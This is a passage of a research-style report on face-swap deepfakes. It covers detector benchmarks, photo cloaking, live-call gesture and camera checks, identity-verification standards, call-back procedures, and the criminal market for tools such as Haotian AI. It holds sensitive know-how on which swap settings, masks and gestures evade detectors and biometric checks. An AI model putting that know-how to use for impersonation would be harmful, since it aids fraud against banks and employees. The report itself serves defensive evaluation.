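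All these experiments used recordings, so they provide little evidence about live conversation. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* used live face swaps, but to test requested gestures and software rather than unaided viewers. Perhaps the nearest evidence comes from *Where extended reality and AI may take us*, which describes a live virtual reality event where two speakers swapped avatars partway through. Many of the audience didn't notice, even though each avatar now had a quite different voice and accent. But people may watch avatars less closely than a face on a video call.

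## Tests of automatic detectors on recorded video

Detectors have ranged from little better than guessing to nearly perfect on swaps made with inswapper_128, the model in Rope. The footage affects detection at least as much as the swapping model does. Some detectors that did very well on fakes made from familiar videos were close to useless on photographs from other sources.

### How a detector learns what to look for

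A detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of face pictures labelled real or fake. During training, it gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the computer adjusts the network's weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. To score a video, the software typically cuts the face out of a sample of frames, scores each one and takes the average. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 frames per video in *Celeb-DF++*.

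Many designers focus the network on a particular kind of flaw. SBI, short for self-blended images, is designed to detect blending edges. Its developers blended each genuine photograph with a slightly altered copy of it, which leaves a seam without involving a second person. This means SBI can be trained without deepfakes. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) lists four flaws that SBI can detect: misplaced facial features, the seam, mismatched colour and inconsistent fine detail.

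Other detectors look for frequency patterns, where "frequency" means how quickly brightness changes across a picture. If the software enlarges a face by inserting the average between neighbouring pixels, brightnesses of 100 and 120 become 100, 110, 120. In real skin, every second pixel would hardly ever be exactly halfway between its neighbours, so this regularity can reveal the enlargement. These patterns are easily disrupted and differ between generators. In Reddy and Das's tests, two frequency-based detectors, LGrad and FreqNet, did little or no better than guessing on most face swaps, but identified pictures from the image generator Midjourney almost perfectly.

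Detectors that compare successive frames can pick up flicker. Some also check for unnatural blinking or head movements, or for the faint changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat. Most of the detectors in the benchmarks below judge each frame separately, so they miss these signs.

A swapped face can also retain some of the performer's appearance. *De-Fake* (Padhi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that compares the suspect picture with a genuine photograph of the person it supposedly shows. It compares features from several layers of a face recognition network, where traces of the performer may remain. Ordinary face recognition would be a poor test, since developers train swapping models to pass it. A company could use this method to protect its executives, but not to check a job applicant it has no genuine photograph of.

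In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) examined what a detector had learned without such steering. They used Xception, a general image network, trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of 1,000 genuine YouTube videos and fakes made from them by four methods. They separated the network's internal activity into 16 patterns and named most of them after parts of the face. Changing these patterns corrected 99.8% of the verdicts on pictures the detector had got wrong, which shows that the patterns influence its decisions.

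One pattern the detector had learned, called "fake-nose", appeared in 91% of test pictures from one face-swapping method, about 60% from the other and only 1% of genuine pictures. It appeared in 3% and 11% of pictures from the two reenactment methods. The pattern was therefore mostly a sign of the two face-swapping methods.

### What an AUC means

Most benchmarks report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine video. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine videos score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a result well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score genuine videos higher than fakes.

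AUC measures only how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine videos. To use a detector, someone must also choose a cut-off score above which a video counts as fake, and a bad choice can make even a detector with a high AUC inaccurate. In one of Pirogov and Artemev's tests, MAT, a detector that concentrates on several small regions of the face, had an AUC of 0.91 but an accuracy of 50% at the usual cut-off of 0.5, because it classified almost every picture as fake. An organisation would therefore need to set the cut-off using genuine videos like the ones it normally receives.

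If the scores for real and fake videos both follow bell curves of equal width, AUC can be converted to d′, the sensitivity measure used for human viewers:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ is the inverse of the function z from the previous section. An AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. With a cut-off midway between the two groups, such a detector would correctly flag 74% of fakes and wrongly flag 26% of genuine videos. If one video in 100 were fake, fewer than 3% of the videos it flagged would be fake.

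### Unfamiliar tools

The generalisation gap is the accuracy a detector loses on fakes made with tools absent from its training. The Celeb-DF++ benchmark is well suited to measuring this gap. It keeps the 590 genuine videos of the older Celeb-DF collection, which had only one kind of face swap, and expands the set of fakes to 53,196, made with 22 methods. Eight of the methods swap faces, and the others perform reenactment or make a face speak to a soundtrack.

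Li, Zhu and colleagues tested 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors' average AUC fell from 0.81 on Celeb-DF to 0.74 on the new collection. Both collections used the same genuine videos, so the fall came from the fakes. Some of the newest detectors had the largest drops. ForensicsAdapter, published in 2025, fell from 0.96 to 0.75, so its score on Celeb-DF was a poor predictor of how well it would detect fakes made with other methods.

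InSwapper (inswapper_128) was the easiest of the eight face-swapping methods to detect. Detectors averaged an AUC of 0.82 on InSwapper, compared with 0.58 on SimSwap. Individual detectors ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on InSwapper. Averaging over 32 frames improved detection, as the average AUC for single frames was 0.77.

The hearing participants in Pasternak and colleagues' experiment, who judged several kinds of fake including inswapper_128 swaps, achieved the equivalent of an AUC of 0.95 by the formula above. They watched different videos from those used to test the detectors and could hear the sound, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a detector will do better than an attentive person.

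It is unclear why InSwapper's swaps were so easy to detect. Its small output and pasted edges may resemble the older fakes in FaceForensics++. The swaps were also made in bulk from 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of people, apparently without manual correction.

### Unfamiliar footage

Other benchmarks give quite different results for the same swapping model. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, used InSwapper and SimSwap to make more than 500,000 still pictures from three photo collections. Six free detectors had overall AUCs of 0.54 to 0.80 on the InSwapper pictures. These fakes had never circulated in the wild, although the paper's title uses that phrase.

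Reddy and Das made new face swaps from the videos in FaceForensics++, including some with InSwapper. Their RLDF benchmark, published in October 2026, has more than two million fake images. All the detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, but not on these new fakes. On full-face InSwapper swaps, ten of the 12 existing detectors, all except LGrad and FreqNet, had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.98.

The table compares detectors that appear in at least two of the benchmarks. All figures are AUCs for InSwapper, measured on single pictures or frames. RECCE learns to reconstruct genuine faces and uses the differences between the reconstruction and the original to find fakes, UCF is designed to isolate flaws shared by many tools, and Effort adapts a large general-purpose image model.

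| Detector | Reddy and Das, full-face swaps | Li, Zhu and colleagues | Pirogov and Artemev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| RECCE | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| SBI | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| UCF | 0.97 | 0.80 | – |
| Effort | 0.98 | 0.84 | – |
| MAT | – | 0.74 | 0.80 |

RECCE's results are excellent in the first column and little better than guessing in the last, although InSwapper generated the new faces in both. The generalisation gap therefore also applies to unfamiliar footage. In Pirogov and Artemev's tests, MAT had an AUC of 0.99 on InSwapper fakes made from one photograph collection and 0.50 on those made from another. A detector that had learned to recognise InSwapper's output would have done well on both, so MAT was probably reacting to something about the picture files or the people in them.

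Even the ranking of swapping models by ease of detection changes between benchmarks. SBI detected InSwapper fakes much more easily than SimSwap fakes in Celeb-DF++, but Pirogov and Artemev found the reverse, with scores of 0.76 for InSwapper and 0.96 for SimSwap. The two benchmarks may have used different versions of SimSwap. Either way, one benchmark isn't enough to call InSwapper easy or hard to detect.

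Reddy and Das also reported results for DeepFaceLab fakes from another collection. Effort and ForensicsAdapter had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on these, but RECCE had only 0.64. An organisation that relied on one older detector could therefore detect one-photo swaps well but miss many made with DeepFaceLab.

Deepfakes that people have posted online are a harder test. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, along with audio and still images, that had circulated during 2024. The AUC of open-source video detectors was 50% lower on this video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. People who post deepfakes rarely say which program they used, so this result can't be attributed to Rope or similar programs. It is still probably a better guide to how a detector will perform on an unknown clip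 than a score from a laboratory collection.

### Swaps that cover only part of the face

Rope's masks can leave the performer's own mouth or eyes in place, so the swap may cover only part of the face. Reddy and Das built RLDF to test detectors on such partial swaps. When only the eyes came from InSwapper, the ten detectors that had done well on full faces had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.91. Detection generally improved as the altered area grew.

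The headline finding, that detectors lose up to 10.5% of their AUC on RLDF, is less convincing. It depends on comparisons with other benchmarks, and nine of the 12 existing detectors had a higher average AUC on RLDF than on the older collections. The comparison between eyes and full faces is better evidence because the footage and the swapping model stay the same.

Swapping only the eyes makes a poor impersonation. A swap that covers most of the face but leaves out one difficult region is more worrying. When the eyes, nose and mouth all came from InSwapper, the same ten detectors had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.98, and most were above 0.9, so leaving some of the performer's own skin in place didn't help much to evade detection in this test.

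### Compression, resizing and restoration

Li, Zhu and colleagues measured how video compression affects eight detectors they had trained only on Celeb-DF. The detectors' average AUC on InSwapper face swaps was 0.76 without extra compression, 0.74 with medium compression and 0.66 with heavy compression. Effort was the best detector at every level, but its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Moderate compression therefore does limited harm to detection, but a clip that people have copied and re-uploaded many times may be much harder to judge.

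Pirogov and Artemev tested the effects of compression, shrinking and face restoration on still images. Each treatment made InSwapper fakes harder for some detectors to catch and easier for others. Restoration, for example, lowered the overall AUC of four detectors and raised that of two. This makes sense because a restorer can hide the softness and seams that one detector relies on while adding artificial texture that another detects.

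These results are hard to apply to videos outside the test because the researchers altered only the fakes. A detector could do well just by recognising compression, and the researchers suspected that two did. Another could do badly because it associated smooth or small pictures with genuine photographs. In practice, genuine videos go through the same services as fakes, and many people use filters that smooth their skin. A better test would alter genuine and fake videos in the same way.

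### Does free software help the defenders?

Free tools let researchers make as many deepfake examples as they want. Pirogov and Artemev, and Reddy and Das, each made huge collections with publicly available models, which they couldn't have done if only criminals had the software. If more varied examples improve detector training, defenders should benefit.

Celeb-DF++ offers some indirect evidence that training on more varied face-swapping methods helps detectors. It reports results for eight detectors trained separately on the four methods in FaceForensics++ and on the single method in Celeb-DF. Their average AUC for InSwapper was 0.85 after training on four methods and 0.76 after training on one. Six of the eight did better with four methods, but Effort did better with one. The two collections also differ in their footage, so variety may not fully explain the difference. None of these three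 benchmarks tested a detector trained on InSwapper's own output, which would measure the benefit directly.

Defenders might also benefit from so many programs sharing one model, because it could leave a common trace in all their videos. InSwapper's high detection rate in *Celeb-DF++* fits this idea, but the sharp drop in RECCE's and Xception's performance on unfamiliar photographs counts against it. Those detectors had not learned to recognise a dependable mark of InSwapper. A trace could still exist, since neither had been trained to look for one. A proper experiment would train a detector on InSwapper swaps from one program and test it on InSwapper swaps from others, with different footage and restorers.

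A counterargument is that the public code produces too many variants for a detector to learn. Processing options matter more here than the roughly 6,700 copies of Roop on GitHub, since a copy that changes only the interface and keeps the same model produces the same pixels. Three output sizes, a choice of two restorers or none, and the option to keep the performer's eyes, mouth, both or neither give 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, before anyone adjusts a mask or corrects the colour.

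Restoration and partial swaps affect detection, but defenders can generate all 36 combinations themselves, and restorers such as GFPGAN are shared almost as widely as the swapping model. I think free software probably helps defenders against people who use the default settings. It helps less against a patient editor, whose corrections differ in every video, and not at all if the detector's owner never retrains it.

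### Altering photographs before anyone copies them

A person could try to prevent face swaps by making their photographs useless as source faces. *NullSwap* (2025) describes a way to do this, often called cloaking. The method changes a photograph so slightly that people shouldn't notice, but enough that a face-recognition network produces the wrong identity embedding. A swapping model that relies on the embedding should then draw somebody else's face.

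Suppose, again using two numbers instead of 512, that a photograph's embedding is (3, 4) and cloaking changes it to (4, −3). The cosine similarity is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the software would treat the two pictures as showing unrelated people. NullSwap's developers trained their model to lower this similarity, the reverse of how developers train a swapping model. Other training losses kept the cloaked picture close to the original.

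Most earlier protection methods altered the target footage to spoil the finished swap. NullSwap argues that this often protects the wrong person. If someone puts a politician's face into a compromising video, the politician needs protection but has no control over the footage. NullSwap was also trained with two face recognition networks, ArcFace and FaceNet, rather than any swapping model, in the hope that it would work against swapping models not tried before.

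The changes are small. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical error of about 2.2 brightness levels out of 255, compared with roughly 2.7 to 3.2 for four earlier methods. The developers report that NullSwap also kept the correct identity out of the swapped face better than earlier methods did.

Cloaking protects a photograph only if it is applied before the photograph is published, and a one-photo model needs only one uncloaked picture. Friends, employers and journalists also publish pictures, and each frame of a recorded talk is another possible source. Cloaking a new profile picture therefore gives very little protection to an executive with ten years of conference videos, though it might give more to a teenager who has never posted a photograph.

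The protection may also be lost when websites shrink and compress uploaded pictures. An earlier method, DF-RAP, needed a model of this compression to make its changes last. Cloaking may also fail against swapping models that don't depend entirely on an embedding, such as DreamID and models trained in DeepFaceLab. A developer who has cloaked examples could train a new recognition network to ignore the changes, while the photographs people have already published would stay as they are.

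## Live sessions that test video calls and identity checks

In a live session, unlike a recording, the defender can ask the other person to do something. Mirsky's *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposes that someone who receives a suspicious call send the caller a task that is easy for a person but hard for deepfake software, such as pressing on their nose or turning around. The latest experiment supports the general idea, but not the best-known tip, asking the caller to put a hand in front of their face.

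### The Brno experiment

*Not All Challenges Are Equal*, published in 2026 by Anton Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology, covers 108 live sessions with six volunteers. Each volunteer recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks, in which software replaced their face with someone else's. Half the attacks used DeepFaceLive with ready-made models of particular people, and half used FaceFusion with inswapper_128, four photographs of each source face and an occlusion mask. The volunteers impersonated 24 people.

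In every session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions, usually six, in random order. The actions included head turns, leans, expressions such as a smile, and covering an eye, the nose or the mouth with a hand. Volunteers also did two actions at once, such as covering the mouth while turning left.

The random order makes it hard to use a pre-rendered swap, because its maker can't know which gestures will be requested. It does not stop a real-time swap, which copies the performer's movements. Completing a head turn is therefore weak evidence that the face is real, and the gestures are mainly meant to cause flaws that a detector can measure.

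The researchers used UCF, one of the detectors from the previous section, and did not train it on output from either program. While people held still, it separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 (95% confidence interval 0.819 to 0.963). Averaged across the requested actions, its AUC was 0.988 (0.966 to 1.000), a gain of 0.110 (0.032 to 0.161). Pairing each of the 72 attacks with each of the 36 genuine sessions gives 2,592 pairs. The detector ranked about 316 of these in the wrong order when people held still and about 31 when they moved.

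The gestures may not explain all of the improvement, because the second score averages several stretches of video, and averaging reduces noise in any measurement. No single kind of action had an AUC above 0.943 against either program, but the average over all of them reached 0.988. The test could have separated the two effects if the volunteers had also held still for as long as the actions lasted. This matters less to an organisation choosing a procedure, since a session with several actions improved detection whatever the reason. The first five actions were enough for an AUC of 0.987.

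Firc and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and limit their conclusions to the people and attacks they tested. Six volunteers are too few to represent a bank's customers, and all six came from one broad ethnic group. They sat in diffuse daylight in front of a good camera. When the researchers left out each volunteer in turn, the AUC stayed between 0.983 and 0.998, so the result didn't depend on any one person.

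### Does a hand over the face still work?

In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 wrote that passing a hand over the face appeared to be the most effective way to expose a live deepfake. A hand had disrupted the swap in its own 70-minute demonstration. The Brno results for each action are much less encouraging. They are shown below as changes relative to holding still, with 95% confidence intervals.

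| Action | DeepFaceLive AUC | Change | FaceFusion AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | – | 0.910 | – |
| Expression | 0.871 | +0.024 (−0.079 to +0.097) | 0.924 | +0.015 (−0.054 to +0.094) |
| Head turn or lean | 0.927 | +0.080 (−0.013 to +0.166) | 0.943 | +0.033 (−0.036 to +0.083) |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | +0.035 (−0.051 to +0.085) | 0.840 | −0.069 (−0.180 to −0.017) |
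| Two things at once | 0.932 | +0.085 (−0.002 to +0.185) | 0.867 | −0.043 (−0.142 to +0.024) |

Only one of the eight intervals excludes zero. In that case, FaceFusion's swaps were harder to detect when the volunteer covered their face with a hand than when they sat still. This is probably because the occlusion mask leaves the hand unaltered, which prevents the flaw the gesture is supposed to cause. The hand also hides part of the swapped face, so the detector has less to examine.

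This explanation is unconfirmed, because the researchers did not run FaceFusion with the mask switched off. The result could also be a fluke. If the eight comparisons were independent and no action made any difference, there would be about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one interval would exclude zero. But JUMPSEC's testers also found in 2026 that a hand no longer spoiled the picture, which makes a fluke less likely.

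The earlier evidence for asking callers to cover their face with a hand comes from *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022), which recorded 47 people performing eight tasks. The recordings were used to make nearly 56,000 deepfakes with three programs: DeepFaceLab, trained separately on each person; FSGAN, an older face-swapper that needs no such training; and a reenactment program. An automated score from 0 to 100% measured how badly each task damaged the fakes. Covering the face with a hand averaged 91%, compared with 27% for head movements and 13% for no task.

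Much of that score came from fakes that did not show the task properly, for example because the software had drawn a face over the hand. Mittal and colleagues thought DeepFaceLab and FSGAN struggled because they lacked a model to separate the face from objects in front of it. Rope, FaceFusion and similar programs now have masks that do this, so the old result is weak evidence of how they would perform.

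*GOTCHA* tested an improved version of DeepFaceLab, with a separate masking model and about three weeks of training on people with plenty of footage. This version coped well with many tasks, especially those that covered the face. However, when viewers saw four different tasks in a row, their average damage score rose to nearly 90%. *GOTCHA* therefore recommends a sequence of random tasks rather than a single one.

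That advice holds up better than the gesture Unit 42 preferred. An interviewer can reasonably ask for several different movements in an unpredictable order, including large head turns. Unit 42 also suggested tilting an ear to the shoulder and looking up or down. These are close to the head movements that worked best in Brno, although the gains there were too uncertain to rank the movements. The interviewer can still ask the caller to move a hand in front of the face. Fingers that vanish into the cheek are a good reason for suspicion, but a hand that looks normal doesn't justify trusting the caller.

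The Brno scores all came from a detector, so it is less certain how much any gesture helps a person watching without software. In *GOTCHA*, 43 viewers separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.886. But the tasks made genuine videos look worse too, raising the viewers' damage scores by 12%, compared with 25% for DeepFaceLab fakes. A flashing light was especially confusing, and viewers sometimes mistook the real lighting change for a flaw.

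Flashing a light was also the task participants were least willing to do in an online meeting. Of the eight, they minded turning their heads least.

### Response time and gaze

The Brno system also measured how long people took to complete each action and pass the software's check. All six volunteers were slower during attacks, by between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds, with a median difference of 1.0 second. Across all actions, the median time was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive.

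Timing alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732 (0.635 to 0.870), which is too weak to use by itself. It was most informative when volunteers covered their faces, with an AUC of 0.800 (0.674 to 0.961). A system that measures both the picture and the delay might therefore still benefit from asking callers to cover their faces with a hand.

The extra second includes the time the computer took to generate the face and deliver the video, and the volunteer's reaction time. It would probably shrink on faster hardware, and a genuine customer with an old phone or a poor connection might be just as slow. Firc and colleagues also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, and didn't record how many there were. An organisation would have to measure normal delays among its own users before choosing a cut-off. The delay is of little use to an interviewer without a timer,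 because people often hesitate for a second before following an odd instruction.

Gaze tracking requires no gestures from the caller. During a one-to-one call, the calling software can determine where the other person's face appears on the caller's screen and estimate from the caller's video where on the screen the caller seems to be looking. People tend to look at the other person's face more while listening and look away more while speaking. A face swap may not reproduce the eyes accurately enough to preserve this pattern.

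*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* describes a test of a detection model on conversations between 47 volunteers and a member of the research team. The conversations averaged about 11 minutes, and the model judged roughly a minute at a time. It was 99% accurate on swaps from FaceShifter, 73% on swaps from DeepFaceLive, and 82% when trained on both together. The data included one genuine recording and two fakes for each volunteer, so always answering "fake" would have scored 67% on the combined test unless the researchers rebalanced the data.

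The researchers made these fakes from recordings after the calls, so nobody was trying to deceive anyone during them. The estimated gaze point was typically off by about 42 millimetres, and slight glare on glasses made it very inaccurate. The researchers also warn that their model could wrongly flag people with a squint or with social differences that affect eye contact. Gaze is promising as an extra signal for calling software, but for now it is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

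### Checking the camera

A defender can also ignore the face and check whether the video comes from a physical or virtual camera. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tested such a check for Verigram, an identity-verification company in Kazakhstan.

The researchers' web page asks the camera to change its picture size and frame rate, compares the request with what the camera reports and delivers, and measures how long the change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware. Cameras, browsers and phones differ so much that no single response shows whether a camera is physical, so a model combines the responses. The researchers did not use the camera's name, because about three-quarters of the attack sessions had no recognisable software name.

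They trained and tested the model on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. Its AUC was above 0.9, but it had to reject a great many genuine users to catch nearly every attack:

| Missed-attack rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even the most lenient setting in this table rejects about one genuine user in seven, which is hard to reconcile with Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' description of the number of false alarms as low. Performance could be worse outside this dataset. For instance, 225 of the 234 sessions on Linux computers were attacks, so the model may have partly learned to recognise Linux. The researchers report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results, but give no figures.

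A simpler measure is to block virtual-webcam software on computers that a company manages. Unit 42 recommends this unless someone has a business reason to use the software, such as producing webinars. The block doesn't affect software on an outside caller's computer.

### Most rejected users are genuine

The complete Brno system, which combined detector scores with the requirement to finish every action in time, accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Overall, 94.4% of its verdicts were correct.

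But two-thirds of the sessions in the experiment were attacks, and at a real bank nearly all would be genuine. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 sessions are attacks and both error rates stay the same:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Genuine users | 11,089 | 88,811 | 99,900 |
| Total | 11,186 | 88,814 | 100,000 |

Only 97 of the 11,186 flagged sessions (0.87%) are attacks, so a bank that treated every flagged person as a fraudster would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The check is still useful because it cuts the share of attacks among accepted sessions from one in 1,000 to about one in 30,000. The sensible response to a flag is therefore a second check of a different kind, and the bank needs enough staff for 11,000 of them.

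The false-rejection rate matters most here. If it fell to 1%, the system would flag 999 genuine users, and about 9% of flags would be attacks. The true rate is very uncertain because the estimate is based on only four rejections in 36 genuine sessions. If those sessions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 26%, but they came from only six people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

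Companies often recommend layers of checks, and the results depend heavily on how the layers are combined. Suppose a bank adds the camera check at its 10% missed-attack setting, and the two systems make their mistakes independently. If the bank flags only sessions that fail both checks, it catches about 87 of the 100 attacks and flags about 1,600 genuine users. If it flags sessions that fail either check, it catches nearly all the attacks but flags about 24,000 genuine users. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap, since someone with an unusual old phone might fail both checks.

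### Standards for injected video

For years, the main international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107, covered only things an attacker physically shows to a camera, such as a mask or a printed photograph. It left out injected video, which replaces the camera's picture before the system analyses it. A product could therefore pass without being tested on face swaps delivered through a virtual camera.

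In November 2024 the European standards body CEN addressed this with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It distinguishes the method an attacker uses to replace the video from the fake video itself. A product can defend against the first by checking the camera and against the second by examining the face. Test laboratories must also measure how well the product accepts genuine users, so it can't do well just by rejecting everyone. The specification rates attacks by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment they need.

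CEN approved the document provisionally for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard. As of mid-2026 it was the only formal specification of its kind in operation, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ETSI TS 119 461, a broader European specification for remote identity verification, already requires providers to test for injected video and document the results.

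The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the CEN specification in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that an international version is due in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still lists that version, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. The volume on enrolling new users, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), requires remote face checks to accept fewer than 7% of spoofing attempts. Providers must have independent laboratories test their systems periodically and must publish the results. But the 7% limit refers to tests under ISO/IEC 30107, which cover masks and photographs held up to a camera, not injected video.

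NIST deals with injected video separately. Its *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake of the person pictured on a stolen driving licence. It recommends combining checks that ask the user to do something with checks that don't, as the Brno system did. It also recommends confirming that the video comes from a trusted camera, protecting the connection to the server and examining the incoming video for signs of forgery. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that in 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turned the new guidelines into criteria that an assessor can check.

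A camera could cryptographically sign its video so that the receiver could confirm which device recorded it. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that this was technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras lack this protection.

A buyer should ask an identity-verification company which attacks a laboratory tested, and what share of genuine users the product rejected at the same setting. A certificate that covers masks and photographs doesn't show that the product can detect live face swaps. These standards also apply to identity services rather than ordinary meetings, so an employee whose manager appears on an ordinary video call has no certified check to rely on.

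### Calling back on a known number

That employee can hang up and telephone the manager. Suppose a finance director appears on a video call and asks Maya, an accountant, to send £200,000 to a new supplier. Maya ends the call and phones the director on the number listed in the company directory to check the request. If the caller was an impersonator, the real director will know nothing about it.

The call-back works because an impersonator whose face and voice are convincing enough for the video call would still need control of the director's telephone to answer Maya. A sharper picture, a better occlusion mask or a faster GPU doesn't provide that control. Every detector in this section might become less accurate as the software improves, but the call-back would work just as well against a perfect face swap.

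False alarms also do much less harm. If a company calls back about every payment to a new account, Maya doesn't need to decide whether the director looked odd, and a genuine director loses two minutes without being accused of anything. A fixed rule makes it easier to question a senior person, which JUMPSEC's colleagues were reluctant to do. If Maya called back only when she felt suspicious, the procedure would again depend on her noticing a flaw.

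The phone number has to come from a record that existed before the request. A number from the caller, or from the message that arranged the meeting, may connect to the impersonator. Maya should also repeat the amount and the account details, because a director who confirms "the payment" may be thinking of another one.

For identity checks, NIST similarly recommends contacting the person through a separate channel, which it calls out-of-band engagement. For example, the service can send a confirmation code to a phone number it has already validated. The 2025 guidelines require the code to have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes. After a successful check, the service must also notify the person at a validated address or number, so that a victim of identity theft has a chance to object.

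Calling back can fail if someone has stolen the director's phone or changed the number in the directory, and a dishonest director can confirm a fraudulent payment even in person. None of the experiments above measured how many frauds call-backs prevent, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than a known success rate.

The procedure is least useful with strangers. An employer has no trusted number for a job applicant it has never met, and calling the number on a fake applicant's CV will reach the impostor. The employer can instead contact the applicant's previous employer through its public switchboard, check the applicant's documents or ask to meet in person before granting access to its systems.

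## Who sells, uses and restricts these tools

Fraudsters and makers of sexual deepfakes mostly use software that other people built for entertainment or visual effects, much of it free. Sellers earn money by providing technical help and custom faces, or by making the video themselves. Shutting down a seller or a website therefore leaves the software in circulation.

### What is on offer

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools that people discussed or advertised on darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed the result into a live identity check. Six preserved subtle facial expressions, and only two had improved blending or coped better with poor light. None could clone a voice.

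Of the 17 tools, about 11 were meant for entertainment and social media, four for professional work such as visual effects, and two apparently for security testing. None was openly designed for fraud, even though the sample was collected partly from places criminals use.

The researchers took these findings from the tools' websites and documentation and did not test the face-swappers. They nevertheless conclude that the 17 tools, plus eight that replace a camera's picture, have shown that moderate-quality swaps can deceive some biometric systems. Developers' own descriptions can't establish that. The paper's average of about two platforms per tool is also hard to reconcile with its figures for desktop, Android, iOS and browser versions, which add up to 19, or about 1.1 per tool. The researchers withheld the tools' names to limit misuse, so readers can't tell whether Rope was among them.

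Five of the eight camera tools were commercial products, priced from about $10 to $3,000. Most seemed unable to defeat modern identity checks reliably.

### What criminals discuss on forums

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro also found criminals relying on general-purpose software. TrendAI's *Deepfake It ‘til You Make It* reports that some deepfake tools made for criminals, which the researchers had seen in a 2024 survey of underground forums, were no longer in use. The researchers think general-purpose programs made these tools obsolete. In November 2024, one forum member posted a detailed guide to Deep-Live-Cam. In January 2025, another offered made-to-order images for defeating identity checks and named DeepFaceLive and DeepFaceLab among the tools used.

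Getting past identity checks seemed to be the most common purpose, probably because an account in someone else's name is useful for laundering money. The January seller claimed to have passed the checks at two cryptocurrency exchanges, but sellers on these forums have an incentive to exaggerate. Trend Micro sells a deepfake detector and doesn't say how many posts or sellers it saw, so its account is better evidence of which programs criminals discuss than of how many criminals use them.

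On one price list, a legal face-swapping website charges $10 per video, and two others start at $9.99 and $19.99 a month. Services that turn ordinary photographs into sexual images cost from about $3 to $22 a month, and some have free plans.

### Haotian AI

Haotian AI is much more expensive and is sold in Chinese through Telegram. In December 2025, Burgess, Newman and Yang reported in WIRED (*The ultra-realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams*) that its sellers had been marketing it to "pig-butchering" scammers, who spend weeks or months winning someone's trust before persuading them to invest in something fake. The program works with WhatsApp and WeChat. Its makers claim that users can adjust up to 50 settings, including cheekbone size and eye position.

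Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, then obtained a copy after weeks of talking to the sellers. In *‘HELLO BOSS’*, which the site published in May 2026, he describes a Microsoft Teams call with a man who normally looked nothing like him but used a gaming laptop to appear with Cox's face. The man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin without breaking the illusion. The fake face even had Cox's stubble and the bags under his eyes.

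Cox sent the sellers a selfie, and his face was ready the same day, according to Huxiu's *崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on his investigation. An identity embedding would normally lose some of the detail he noticed, so Haotian may train or adjust something for each customer's chosen face. That would fit with the extra charge for a chosen face, but the published accounts don't explain the method.

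Huxiu reports that spreading the fingers could still distort the swapped face and make an eyeball suddenly bulge. The performer also can't look too different from the person being impersonated. Haotian's sellers had evidently prepared for the hand test described in the previous section. *Haotian AI*, an article on the fraud-prevention blog Frank on Fraud, describes advertisements promising that users could cover and pinch their faces without any flaws. The advertisements came after the Hong Kong police had advised people to ask suspicious callers to wave a hand.

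Huxiu also reports that the detector Xception classified nearly all of Haotian's output as genuine. Xception is an old design that also did badly on some inswapper_128 swaps, so this result doesn't show that Haotian's output could evade newer detectors.

In April 2026, the company began selling help with face checks, including those that banks use. Neither Cox's call nor the Xception result is a test of that service.

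### What it costs and earns

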